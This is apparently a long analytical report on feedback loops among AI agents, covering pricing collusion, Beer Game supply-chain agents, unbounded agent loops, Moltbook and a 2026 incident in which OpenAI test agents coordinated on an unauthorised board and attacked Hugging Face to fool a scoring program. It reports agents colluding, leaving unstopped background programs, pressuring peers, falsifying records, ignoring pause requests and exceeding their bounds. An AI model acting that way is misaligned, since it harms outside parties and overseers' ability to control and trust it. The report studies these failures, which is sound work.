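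Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining on a much larger scale in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. People from many countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then met in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, and dominant ones tended to claim a larger share of the gains. Some entrants used prompt injection, hiding commands for the other side's agent in a message. Each negotiation was separate, so a bad deal did not affect the price in the next one, as it could in a market where agents look up recent deals before they bargain.

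When two sellers keep responding to each other's last price, prices usually fall. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes a game between two pricing agents in which one firm opened at 40 and the other at 70. The cheaper firm sold 60 units and the other sold none. One round is too little to show where prices would have gone, but the second firm had a clear reason to lower its price.

Over many rounds, agents can also learn not to undercut each other. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which agents set prices repeatedly. Without being told to collude, the agents soon reached prices above the competitive level and kept them there. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The researchers' analysis suggests that the agents held back from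 cutting prices partly to avoid starting a price war.

This loop stabilized, unlike the one that raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million. Each agent had a reason not to undercut the other as long as the other held back too, so small price changes died out and customers kept paying too much. This harm may be common, but it is slow, and a competition authority could order refunds or fines afterwards.

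### The bullwhip effect

Small changes in demand can cause larger and larger swings in orders further up a supply chain. Businesses knew of this "bullwhip effect" long before AI agents existed.

Suppose a shop buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a factory. Customers have been buying 100 units a week. All three businesses follow the same sensible rule of keeping enough stock for two weeks at the current rate of sales. To keep the sums simple, deliveries are instant. Then customers start buying 110 units a week and continue at that rate.

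The shop has to replace the 110 units it sold and raise its stock from 200 to 220, so it orders 130. The wholesaler's sales therefore rise from 100 to 130. It replaces those 130 units and adds 60 to its stock, so it orders 190. The factory's sales rise from 100 to 190, and it makes 370 units, 190 to replace what it sold and 180 to add to its stock.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
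|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 2 the shop has enough stock and orders only 110. The wholesaler takes this for a fall in demand and cuts its own order to 70. The factory, which had been producing nearly four times its normal output, shuts down for a week, even though customers never bought less than before.

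Each stage triples the change it receives. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures the bullwhip effect similarly, as the ratio of variability between one stage and the next. Orders travel in one direction and stop at the factory, so they are steady again by week 4, even though such a ratio looks like a gain above 1. A loop forms if the factory cannot make 370 units and rations its supply among customers. Buyers who expect to get half of what they order will order twice as much, which makes the shortage look worse and leads others to do the same.

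### Agents in the Beer Game

The standard experiment on the bullwhip effect is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players each run one business in a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how much to order, but only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players cannot talk to one another, and shipments typically take two weeks. Many players forget about beer that is already on its way and order it again.

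In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with agents and compared them with over 100 students who had played the game at Georgia Tech. Many older models ran up costs about ten times those of the students. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke the rules in more than a quarter of cases.

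Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 70 percent. The best result came from Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, after the researchers improved its instructions, shared selected data among the agents and capped their spending. Its average costs over 30 games were up to 80 percent below the students'. Better models reduced the amplification in this task because it requires recognising that a sudden large order may not mean a large rise in demand.

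A low average can hide a few very bad games. Long and colleagues ran the same game repeatedly with identical customer demand and found that agents made different decisions each time. The differences were small at the retailer and grew towards the factory, and they could also grow from week to week as early orders altered later stocks. The researchers call this the "agent bullwhip". Randomness in the models' answers was enough to start it. Asking a model several times and combining its answers did not eliminate the effect, but training a model on the costs of the whole chain reduced it, as did hard limits on orders.

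Sharing information also helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which letting human players see one another's inventories reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

The Beer Game also fixes the pace at one order a week. If goods took two weeks to arrive, an agent that reordered every hour could place 336 orders before the first delivery. This is harmless if the agent keeps track of what is already on its way, but otherwise it could commit its owner to a year's supply over a weekend.

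### What simulations leave out

No one loses real money in these experiments, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. Owners with their savings at stake might tell their agents to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. But the bank in FRAIL has no deposit insurance. The US government insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households would gain nothing by joining a run, and a well-informed agent would have no reason to join one for them.

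The experiments also leave out the law. A bankruptcy court can stop creditors from racing one another to collect, the kind of race that ruined the borrower in the debt game, and sellers can refuse an order that is obviously a mistake. But legal protection takes time. The software in FRAIL enforced every promise instantly, while real depositors forming a coalition would have to trust one another or draw up contracts, and a run might be over before they had finished.

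Most of these populations also consisted of copies of one model. Mixing models could help a great deal in some cases. The bank survived all five ordinary runs with DeepSeek's agents as depositors and failed in all five with GPT-5.6 Sol's. If seven of the fifteen depositors had kept their money in the bank, as DeepSeek's agents tended to, it would have survived whatever the other eight did. However, DeepSeek's agents might have withdrawn their money too if GPT-5.6 Sol's agents were doing so. In the debt game, DeepSeek's agents did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, losing all five runs.

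Finally, nobody in the simulation steps in to stop the bank run. Fu and colleagues recall that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, depositors asked for more than $40 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next day and promised two days later that every depositor would get all their money, which helped to keep the panic from spreading. The FRAIL bank can process withdrawals fast enough to fail in three rounds. Regulators would have time to do something similar if each round represented a day, but if agents could complete a round in a few seconds, the bank would fail before regulators could respond.

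## Reports of deployed agents caught in loops

Deployed agents do get caught in loops, usually because no rule makes them stop, which is a simpler cause than the fear that drives a bank run. Many of these loops involve only one agent and its tools, so they can waste money without any other agent reacting.

### How an agent fails to stop

An agent's harness calls the model again after every action. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built early agents this way in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. After each step, their software added the latest action and its result to the model's next prompt. A run ended when the agent gave an answer or met a stopping condition, such as getting stuck in a repetitive loop. A person also monitored the runs and could step in.

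If nobody is watching, whether an agent continues may depend entirely on the model's own output. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, give an example from Bisheng, a public software project. One of its functions keeps calling a model for as long as the replies request a tool. When the model requests a web search, the function adds the request to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The loop ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool, and there is no limit on calls or time.

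Frameworks for building agents offer limits, such as a maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues point out that developers may leave these limits out, set them badly or attach them to the wrong part of the program. For example, a writing agent might be limited to ten turns, while a reviewing agent can reject its work any number of times. The count restarts after each rejection, so the two could go on forever without the writer exceeding its limit.

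In *Bug Loop with Gemini Model*, a thread on a Google developer forum, a user complained that an agent kept replying to its own messages, which rapidly increased the user's costs. Another user had the same problem.

Each round costs more as the conversation grows. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. If each round adds 500 tokens and the model rereads everything, it reads about 2.5 million tokens in 100 rounds and about 10 million in 200, so twice as many rounds cost about four times as much. The cost still grows far more slowly than it would with a gain above 1, because each round costs a fixed amount more than the last rather than a fixed percentage more. The simplest of Kinniment and colleagues' agents dropped its earliest actions from the conversation when the text became too long. That limits the cost of each round, but an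 agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt may repeat it.

### Unbounded loops in public code

To find out how common such code is, Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their tool analyzes code without running it. It maps how the parts of a program call one another, including connections that a framework makes automatically, then searches for loops that can repeat a costly step, such as a call to a model, without an effective limit.

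The tool found 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed these to 74 warnings. Two of the researchers checked each warning by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. In the six false alarms, the loop had a limit that the tool had missed.

In 17 of the 68 loops, the program could retry without limit after something went wrong, and in 16 it could keep calling tools indefinitely. Another 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In one simple case, a virtual assistant from the chip maker NVIDIA, if the model returned an empty reply, the program prompted the model again for a real one, with no limit on the number of attempts.

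The 47 projects make up 0.7 percent of those scanned, but that isn't the rate at which agents fail. The scan confirmed that their loops could run without end but didn't measure how often they do. Most models presumably give a usable reply after a try or two. Some of the projects may have hardly any users, since a project needed only one GitHub star to be included. A spending cap on the owner's account would also stop a loop that looks unlimited in the code.

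The count could also be too low. The tool handles only Python programs written with one of eight frameworks. Hou and colleagues checked the warnings from two other methods and found seven loops that the tool had missed. But they ran those methods only on the 264 projects that already had candidates, so they did not look for missed loops in the other 6,285. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times agents ran and how many of those runs failed to stop.

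### Nine days of conversation

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had email accounts, their own virtual computers and access to the chat platform Discord. Although this was a laboratory study, the accounts and software were real.

The looping experiment began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents to write more every few messages. The researchers then tried four ways to produce a real loop.

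They first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, decided the files were stable and stopped. They then asked it to record the time of each check in the file it was monitoring, so that every check would cause a change. Instead of looping itself, Ash wrote two small programs to do the work in the background and announced that the setup was complete. Neither program had an end condition. When someone asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down. But it left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

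In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so the two could compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes, and Flux ended it without help.

Only the fourth attempt produced a long conversation. A person who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. The owner intervened after more than a week.

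This cost very little. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost $1.50, or about 17 cents a day. The total could be higher if the 60,000 excludes text that the agents reread. If they wrote 200 messages of 300 tokens each and reread the entire conversation every time, they would have read about six million tokens, which would cost $150 at the same price, still a modest sum for nine days of unsupervised activity.

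The background programs may matter more than the conversation. Anyone reading the chat can see that two agents are still talking, but a program an agent started last month may go unnoticed for as long as the server runs. Ash's two programs did little, but agents that regularly leave programs running would gradually fill their owners' systems with forgotten processes.

### Stories of much larger bills

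Press accounts describe far more expensive loops. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* retells a story about four agents, assigned to research, analysis, verification and summaries, that messaged one another for eleven days. The owners reportedly noticed only when they received a bill for $47,000. Anhaia traces the story to a Medium post that another outlet picked up in November 2025. freeCodeCamp describes a July 2025 case in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code supposedly spent between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours.

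These sums are possible. At $25 per million tokens, $47,000 pays for about 1.9 billion tokens, over 30,000 times as many as Ash and Flux used. Four agents could reach that total in eleven days if each reread a conversation of 100,000 tokens every 200 seconds. The reported loop, in which a verifying agent keeps sending work back to an analysing agent, is also the kind that Hou and colleagues found in real code.

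But retellings are weak evidence of how much the loops cost. The weekly bills that circulate with the $47,000 story cover four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with an eleven-day loop. In the Claude Code case, the highest figure is three times the lowest, which suggests that someone estimated the cost instead of reading it off an invoice.

Other press accounts describe loops that are wasteful but not disastrous. Fortune (2026) quoted an essay by Sivulka, who believes that almost nobody in a company can explain a task clearly enough for an agent. He says agents given bad instructions call themselves repeatedly to correct the results, which he calls "spending tokens on spending tokens". If he is right, looping could cost a lot in total even if no single loop is dramatic.

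### Three loops in working systems

In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff created HurumoAI, a small technology company staffed by five AI agents. In *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), an episode of his podcast Shell Game, he explained that an incoming email or a message on the chat platform Slack triggered an agent. The agent then decided whether the message required a response and, if so, did the work, replied and saved a summary to its memory. Since one agent's reply could trigger another agent, the company's chat was a feedback loop from the start.

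One day Ratliff joked that the team should hold a meeting away from the office. Futurism quotes him calling the joke "a trigger for a series of tasks". He left to do other work while the agents planned a wilderness trip. According to R&D World, they exchanged over 150 messages in two hours and used up $30 of credit.

Accounts differ on what ended the loop. R&D World reported that Ratliff shut the agents down. Science News interviewed him for *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, which reports that the agents stopped only when the prepaid credit ran out. His remark that they had "talked themselves to death" fits the second version better. If that version is right, an ordinary billing arrangement stopped the loop. Ratliff and his technical adviser later limited the number of turns each agent could take in a meeting, and the agents often wasted those turns on compliments.

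The second loop occurred on 15 January 2026 on the GitHub page for Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* explains that an automated program labels each problem report on submission. That day, one program added a label marking a report as needing sorting. A second program wrongly treated the first as unauthorized and removed the label, and the first put it back. According to a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced on the website frontpage, a single report gained about 4,600 further entries in less than a day. At least four other reports opened that day had the same problem.

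Several people in the discussion assumed they were watching an AI agent argue with itself. Others noticed that the programs posted the same two messages every time and concluded that a language model probably hadn't written them. If so, the loop used little computation, although it may have sent thousands of emails to people who followed the page. It apparently ended when the project's developers corrected the permission check. As with the two pricing programs on Amazon, each program followed a sensible rule and reacted only to the other.

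In the third example, Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in 2025. The company later added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving away so much. The Decoder reported that the two spent nights discussing "eternal transcendence". The business still made money, and discounts fell by about 80 percent. But Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests for special deals eight times as often as it refused them. An owner who relies on a second agent to stop the first should therefore check how often it does so.

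### Repetition and growth

Most of these loops repeated without growing. Ash and Flux each sent one reply per message, and the two labelling programs each reversed one change at a time, so both loops had a gain of exactly 1 and continued until a person intervened. Conversations between copies of the same model can also settle into a pattern. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalled that when copies of Anthropic's Claude talked freely, nearly all the conversations moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss.

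Ratliff's agents came closer to growth, because each message could trigger up to four others. Agents stayed silent when they judged a reply unnecessary, so the gain depended on how often they replied. If each agent answered one message in four, the gain was 1 and the chat could continue at a steady pace. If each answered half the messages, the gain was 2, and the agents would have passed 150 messages after seven rounds of replies. The chat lasted two hours at little more than one message a minute, which suggests an average gain near 1, but confirming this would require the timing of the messages.

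A small change could have made the laboratory loop grow too. Ash and Flux shared their Discord server with two other agents. If the researchers had told all four to answer every message separately, each message would have drawn three replies, for a total of 364 messages after five rounds, including the first. The agents might have combined their answers or run out of budget before then. Still, an exchange between two agents is a poor test of what a larger group would do.

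A cascade also has to reach new systems. The conversation between Ash and Flux left behind a protocol and a scheduled job, and the labelling programs may have filled some inboxes, but neither set off loops elsewhere. These few cases are not a representative sample, because Ratliff was making a podcast and Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures to publish, whereas a company that had lost a million dollars might prefer not to disclose it.

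Email loops have already gone further. In the Hacker News discussion, a former employee of an internet provider recalled one from the mid-1990s in which undeliverable messages went back to a mailing list. The list sent them to all its members, which produced more undeliverable messages. The traffic overwhelmed the mail systems of two internet providers and a college before anyone worked out how to stop it.

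Another participant recalled setting up automatic replies with a friend at school about 20 years ago. Warnings that their mailboxes were full triggered more replies, and after some hours the mail server failed. The school's logins ran on the same server, so teachers could not take attendance, and the technicians had to restore a two-week-old backup. Both stories are anonymous recollections, but the mechanisms are easy to follow. The mailing list turned one message into many, and the shared server let an email failure spread to logins.

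## Observations of very large groups of interacting agents

The loops in working systems involved at most a handful of agents. Two cases from 2026 involved thousands, and nobody planned what those agents did together. One is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The other is a July incident in which agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

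### Moltbook's real size

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, with communities, posts, comments and votes, but only agents are supposed to write on it. Most of them run on OpenClaw, and their owners influence them through private instructions. Within weeks the site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents.

That number is misleading. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled these accounts, an average of 88 each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site for its first eight months and counted about 185,000 agents that posted or commented, roughly 12 percent of those registered. The early growth came from the launch and did not sustain itself. Activity peaked at about 124,000 agents a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90 percent. By October agents still wrote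 some 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active daily.

### What spread and what faded

Individual posts also quickly drew fewer comments as they aged. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post drew comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Most posts went quiet within a few hours, though a few stayed active for days. The pattern was the same in samples from seven different months.

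The shape of the discussions is evidence about gain, the average number of further replies that each reply provokes. If gain were about one, a discussion with 100 times as many comments would be about ten times as deep. On Moltbook it would be only about 1.6 times as deep, because most agents replied to the original post rather than to one another. However, this analysis covers only discussions with fewer than 100 comments. The half a percent of posts with more than that attracted about 62 percent of all comments, and any runaway discussion would be among them.

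*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measured how quickly the distinctive features of an opening post disappeared as agents replied to one another. The features halved in 0.72 conversation steps when the post seemed to come from an agent acting alone, and in 0.58 steps when a person seemed to be behind it. These half-lives correspond to gains of about 0.38 and 0.30 per step, well below 1. But these gains describe only the content of the conversation, and an agent could still act on something it had read after the replies had moved on to other subjects.

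Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, found 10,323 cascades of repeated text in about three weeks. Most were small and a few were enormous. Each tenfold increase in minimum size made cascades about 37 times as rare. An agent's first few encounters with a phrase made it more likely to repeat the phrase, but further encounters added less and less. So agents did not need to encounter a phrase from many sources before repeating it, which makes it easier for small outbreaks to start. However, the study defines cascades broadly, so two agents using the same two-word phrase can be enough. The researchers classed only six of the cascades as spreading a behaviour.

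Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) came to a more alarming conclusion in *Behind the Prompt*. They tracked mentions of 47 capabilities during the site's first twelve days, including harmless ones (such as using GitHub), "dual-use" ones (such as trading) and risky ones (such as prompt injection). Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. They also calculated the reproduction number (the epidemiologists' term for the branching ratio), which was 1.26 for risky capabilities, 2.33 for harmless ones and 3.53 for dual-use ones, all above the threshold of 1.

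I would not be justified in reading these as measured gains, and neither would anyone else.

The formula behind them is R = 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of capability-mentioning agents that had mentioned a given kind of capability by the end. R therefore exceeds 1 as soon as a single agent mentions it, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge. If every owner had installed the same trading tool before their agent joined, R would be high even though nothing passed between agents. The doubling time has a similar problem, because the site was growing very quickly during those twelve days.

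A better test compared the real dates of the mentions with shuffled dates to see whether the mentions clustered more than they would by chance. Mentions of harmless and dual-use capabilities did, which suggests some real spread, but mentions of risky capabilities did not.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that R would stay above 1 even if transmission fell by 70 percent. But they state that R falls in proportion to transmission, so a 70 percent cut would lower R to 0.70 for harmless capabilities and 0.38 for risky ones, and both would die out. Their figures match a calculation that reduces f instead, and reducing f can never bring R below 1.

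### How much people steered, and what harm resulted

Agents on OpenClaw normally wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent that posts regularly is probably acting alone, while one that posts irregularly is probably being prompted by a person. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were regular, 54.8 percent were irregular and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six episodes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments before the site's operators intervened and 0.5 percent afterward.

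Timing is an imperfect guide, since a person can also schedule posts at regular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a single post whether the agent came up with it, because the agent's owner might have secretly asked for it. This uncertainty weakens the reassuring findings about Moltbook as much as the alarming ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether the agents learned from one another. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted their communities' norms. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) suggests that this may only be a reaction to whatever text an agent has just read, because the agents keep no lasting memory of their interactions. Even without memory, a bad habit could persist if new posts kept renewing it. The agents in the laboratory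 experiments on opinions had no memory either, yet some groups' opinions stayed stuck.

Most of the known harm came from poor security. An exposed database let people post as any agent, and the site went offline for 44 hours. An automated search for text patterns by Zerhoudi and colleagues flagged 26.8 percent of posts for disclosing private information, such as passwords or an owner's identity, though some of these will be false alarms. According to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), an earlier study found language urging readers to act in 18.4 percent of posts, but the posts don't show how many agents obeyed.

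### Five days in July

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the incident at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

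The board grew quickly at first. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on it, so their number had doubled about every half hour. Three hours later there were 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Many more arrived on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches of agents. Much of the later growth therefore came from new agents rather than from spread among existing ones.

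The attack spread differently, by drawing in agents already on the board. Until 11 July, most of them had been working on ways to fool the program they expected to score their answers. Early that morning, one agent announced a success against Hugging Face and another confirmed it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. By the afternoon, roughly 60 percent of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

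Few of these agents seem to have needed orders. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The systems found that 25 had been directly assigned and 97 were interested in the scoring program. Recruitment was more forceful in other projects on the board. One coordinating agent appointed recruiters to look for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. The recruiters pressed these agents to run experiments that could ruin the agents' own tests, and several gave in, reasoning that the group would benefit.

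Refusals were rare. The investigators describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Such checks worked only if other agents had time to respond, and one agent waited about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

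At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. This was not a response by OpenAI to the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut the agents down, but they don't know which. Agents were also putting less effort into the attack by then, because it had revealed nothing useful about the scoring program. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

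OpenAI had missed some earlier signs. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. In early July its security staff rebuilt the affected system after an outage, which erased the board, but did not realise what the board had been for. Agents set up a new one within about a day of the tests restarting. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI then contacted the company without knowing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July and found the next day that they were.

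Most of the active agents joined the attack within a day, while OpenAI took more than a week to find out. Hugging Face, which could see the damage more easily, needed about two days to shut the agents out. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody can undo that copying, but the harm was modest compared with a blackout or a shortage of medicine.

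### Whether this was a disaster without a culprit

The incident included a feedback loop in which one agent's success attracted others, whose discoveries gave still more agents a reason to join. Erasing the board did not prevent a new board from appearing. This resembles Critch's idea of a process that continues no matter who carries it out.

But the agents also had much in common. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on the same unreleased model. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents running the same model on the same kind of hopeless task would often have reached the same idea independently, so some of the 90 percent participation may reflect correlated error rather than herding.

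The agents also shared a goal, which was to get a passing score. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds but did it anyway. This is quite unlike a disaster in which every agent does its own job sensibly but their combined actions cause harm. A shopper's agent and a power company's agent have no common test to pass, so neither has an obvious reason to join the other's project. The incident is much better evidence that agents with a shared bad aim can organise quickly than that a disaster can happen without such an aim.

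The agents were also being tested with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold under the settings used in ChatGPT. If each agent were a hundred times less likely to join, each message would recruit about a hundredth as many agents, and a spread like this one would probably die out at once. But the hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, and other companies' agents may run with weaker safeguards.

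One part of the story bears directly on disasters that nobody intends. Hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist because a false belief spread through the group and nothing corrected it. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the answers they needed, but they believed, from a public paper about the test, that the scoring program would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Agents stopped running once they submitted an answer, so they could not tell the others whether it had passed.

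Cotra takes a darker view of the incident as a whole. She personally judged it to be more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover by AI. She also expected that within about another six months, agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her argument depends on agents sharing an aim and concealing it, which is a different danger from an accidental cascade.

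OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot, but gives a more mundane explanation. It says the agents were cheating on tasks they could not solve, rarely gave up, and adopted goals from one another too readily. It also says the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", since agents got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI has an interest in attributing the incident to problems that better training can fix, though the investigators found similar confusion among the agents.

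Wijk and colleagues found that agents tampered with their records mainly to fool the scoring program and only rarely reasoned about deceiving people. Some press coverage went further than this evidence. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026) describes the agents as hiding their tracks from human researchers.

### Comparisons nobody could make

Neither case has a comparison group of the same agents doing the same tasks without a message board, so nobody knows how many would have attacked an outside company on their own. The closest comparison is another board, which agents in the same tests had started about five hours earlier but which never became as popular. Small differences in timing or visibility may explain why, much as they decided which songs became hits in the laboratory. OpenAI could learn more by repeating the tests in a sealed copy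 of the system and giving only some groups a board.

The records also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and expect that others remain. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the following week, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The biggest gap in the Moltbook records is the owners' private instructions. The archive that Yee and Koh used also does not record which model each agent ran on.

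Both cases are also well known because they were unusual. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during testing too, Axios reported, so OpenAI's experience was not unique. But companies have little reason to publish reports on uneventful cases, such as a thousand agents that found a shared folder and ignored it. Without a count of those cases, no one can estimate from two dramatic ones how often large groups of agents get out of control.

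## Software maintenance and the outages of November 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but agents also change software that people use every day. *How are AI agents used?*, the British study of agent tools, found that software work made up 67 percent of published tools and 90 percent of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026.

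Problems can also spread widely through software because programs share so much code. Most programs contain packages, ready-made pieces of code that thousands of other programs may share, and many computers install updates automatically. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was a correlated failure rather than a cascade, because no computer passed the fault to another, but the update reached them all before anyone could stop it.

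In November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week, and many people suspected that AI was behind them.

### How one change could lead to another

Suppose that 60 programs rely on a typical package and that a hasty change to it breaks 2 percent of them, or 1.2 programs on average. If agents repair those programs with equally hasty changes, and 60 more programs rely on each of them, the gain is 1.2, meaning that each round breaks an average of 1.2 times as many programs as the last. Human maintainers might take a week over each round, while agents could finish one in minutes.

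Automatic tests do the most to limit this feedback. If they catch half of the harmful changes before release, the gain in this example falls to 0.6. Reid and colleagues point out that software suits agents unusually well because programs can check the results and errors show up quickly. Both are less true of faults that appear only under heavy load.

Reid and colleagues cite the British study's rise in signs of AI authorship, from 6 to 62 percent in about a year, as evidence that agents increasingly shape the tools other agents use. The figures are accurate but cover only new servers. The share across all servers in the study was 28 percent, and neither measure shows how well the code works. The study's researchers considered large-scale risks of this kind "mostly theoretical".

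### The patching loop

A more specific theory is that AI finds security flaws faster, so organisations rush to patch them. The rushed patches break services, and repairing those services requires more rushed changes.

The first link is well documented. HeadTopics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026) reports that the security firm Qualys found Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Another firm, VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have used only 1,363 of them, so most patches could wait for proper testing.

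But waiting to install updates has become riskier. Google warned that attackers now use AI systems to scan updates, identify the flaw each one fixes and build an attack on that flaw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. Publishing a patch can therefore put pressure on everyone who hasn't installed it to do so quickly.

Most of the evidence for hasty patching is testimony. *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes closed briefings in which bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that organisations were installing many patches at once on systems not designed for it. The report relies on three unnamed sources. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, told reporters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and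 without full testing.

Hurried changes can plausibly break services, but it is harder to show that they did so in November. The last link, from repairs to further hurried changes, is an inference. No public account traces such a chain, and at least one organisation responded by slowing down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped installing the type of router involved in its outage.

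More patches can cause more outages even without a self-sustaining loop. If one patch in 500 breaks an important service and each failure leads to ten more hurried patches, the gain is only 0.02, so the loop adds about 2 percent to the number of patches. But twenty times as many patches would cause about twenty times as many failures. For the loop to sustain itself, each failure would have to lead to 500 hurried patches, or haste would have to make patches much more likely to cause failures.

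### Microsoft's gateway servers

| Organisation | Start | Scale | Stated cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | Users in more than 70 countries | Dormant defect, extra traffic and missing capacity | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| US air traffic control | 13 November | 17 of 22 regional control centres | Router installation on a faulty line | Ground stop of 4 hours 21 minutes |
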